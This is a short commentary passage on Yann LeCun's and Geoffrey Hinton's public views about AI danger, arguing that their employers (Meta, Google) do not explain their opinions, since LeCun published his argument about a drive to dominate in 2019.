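The careers of LeCun and Hinton show how little can be inferred from an expert's employer. LeCun dismissed the danger while working for Meta, which gave away powerful models and had reason to oppose limits on them. Hinton left Google before speaking freely about the danger. Each man's opinion could be attributed to his situation, but LeCun had published his argument about the drive to dominate in 2019, years before governments considered restricting such models.
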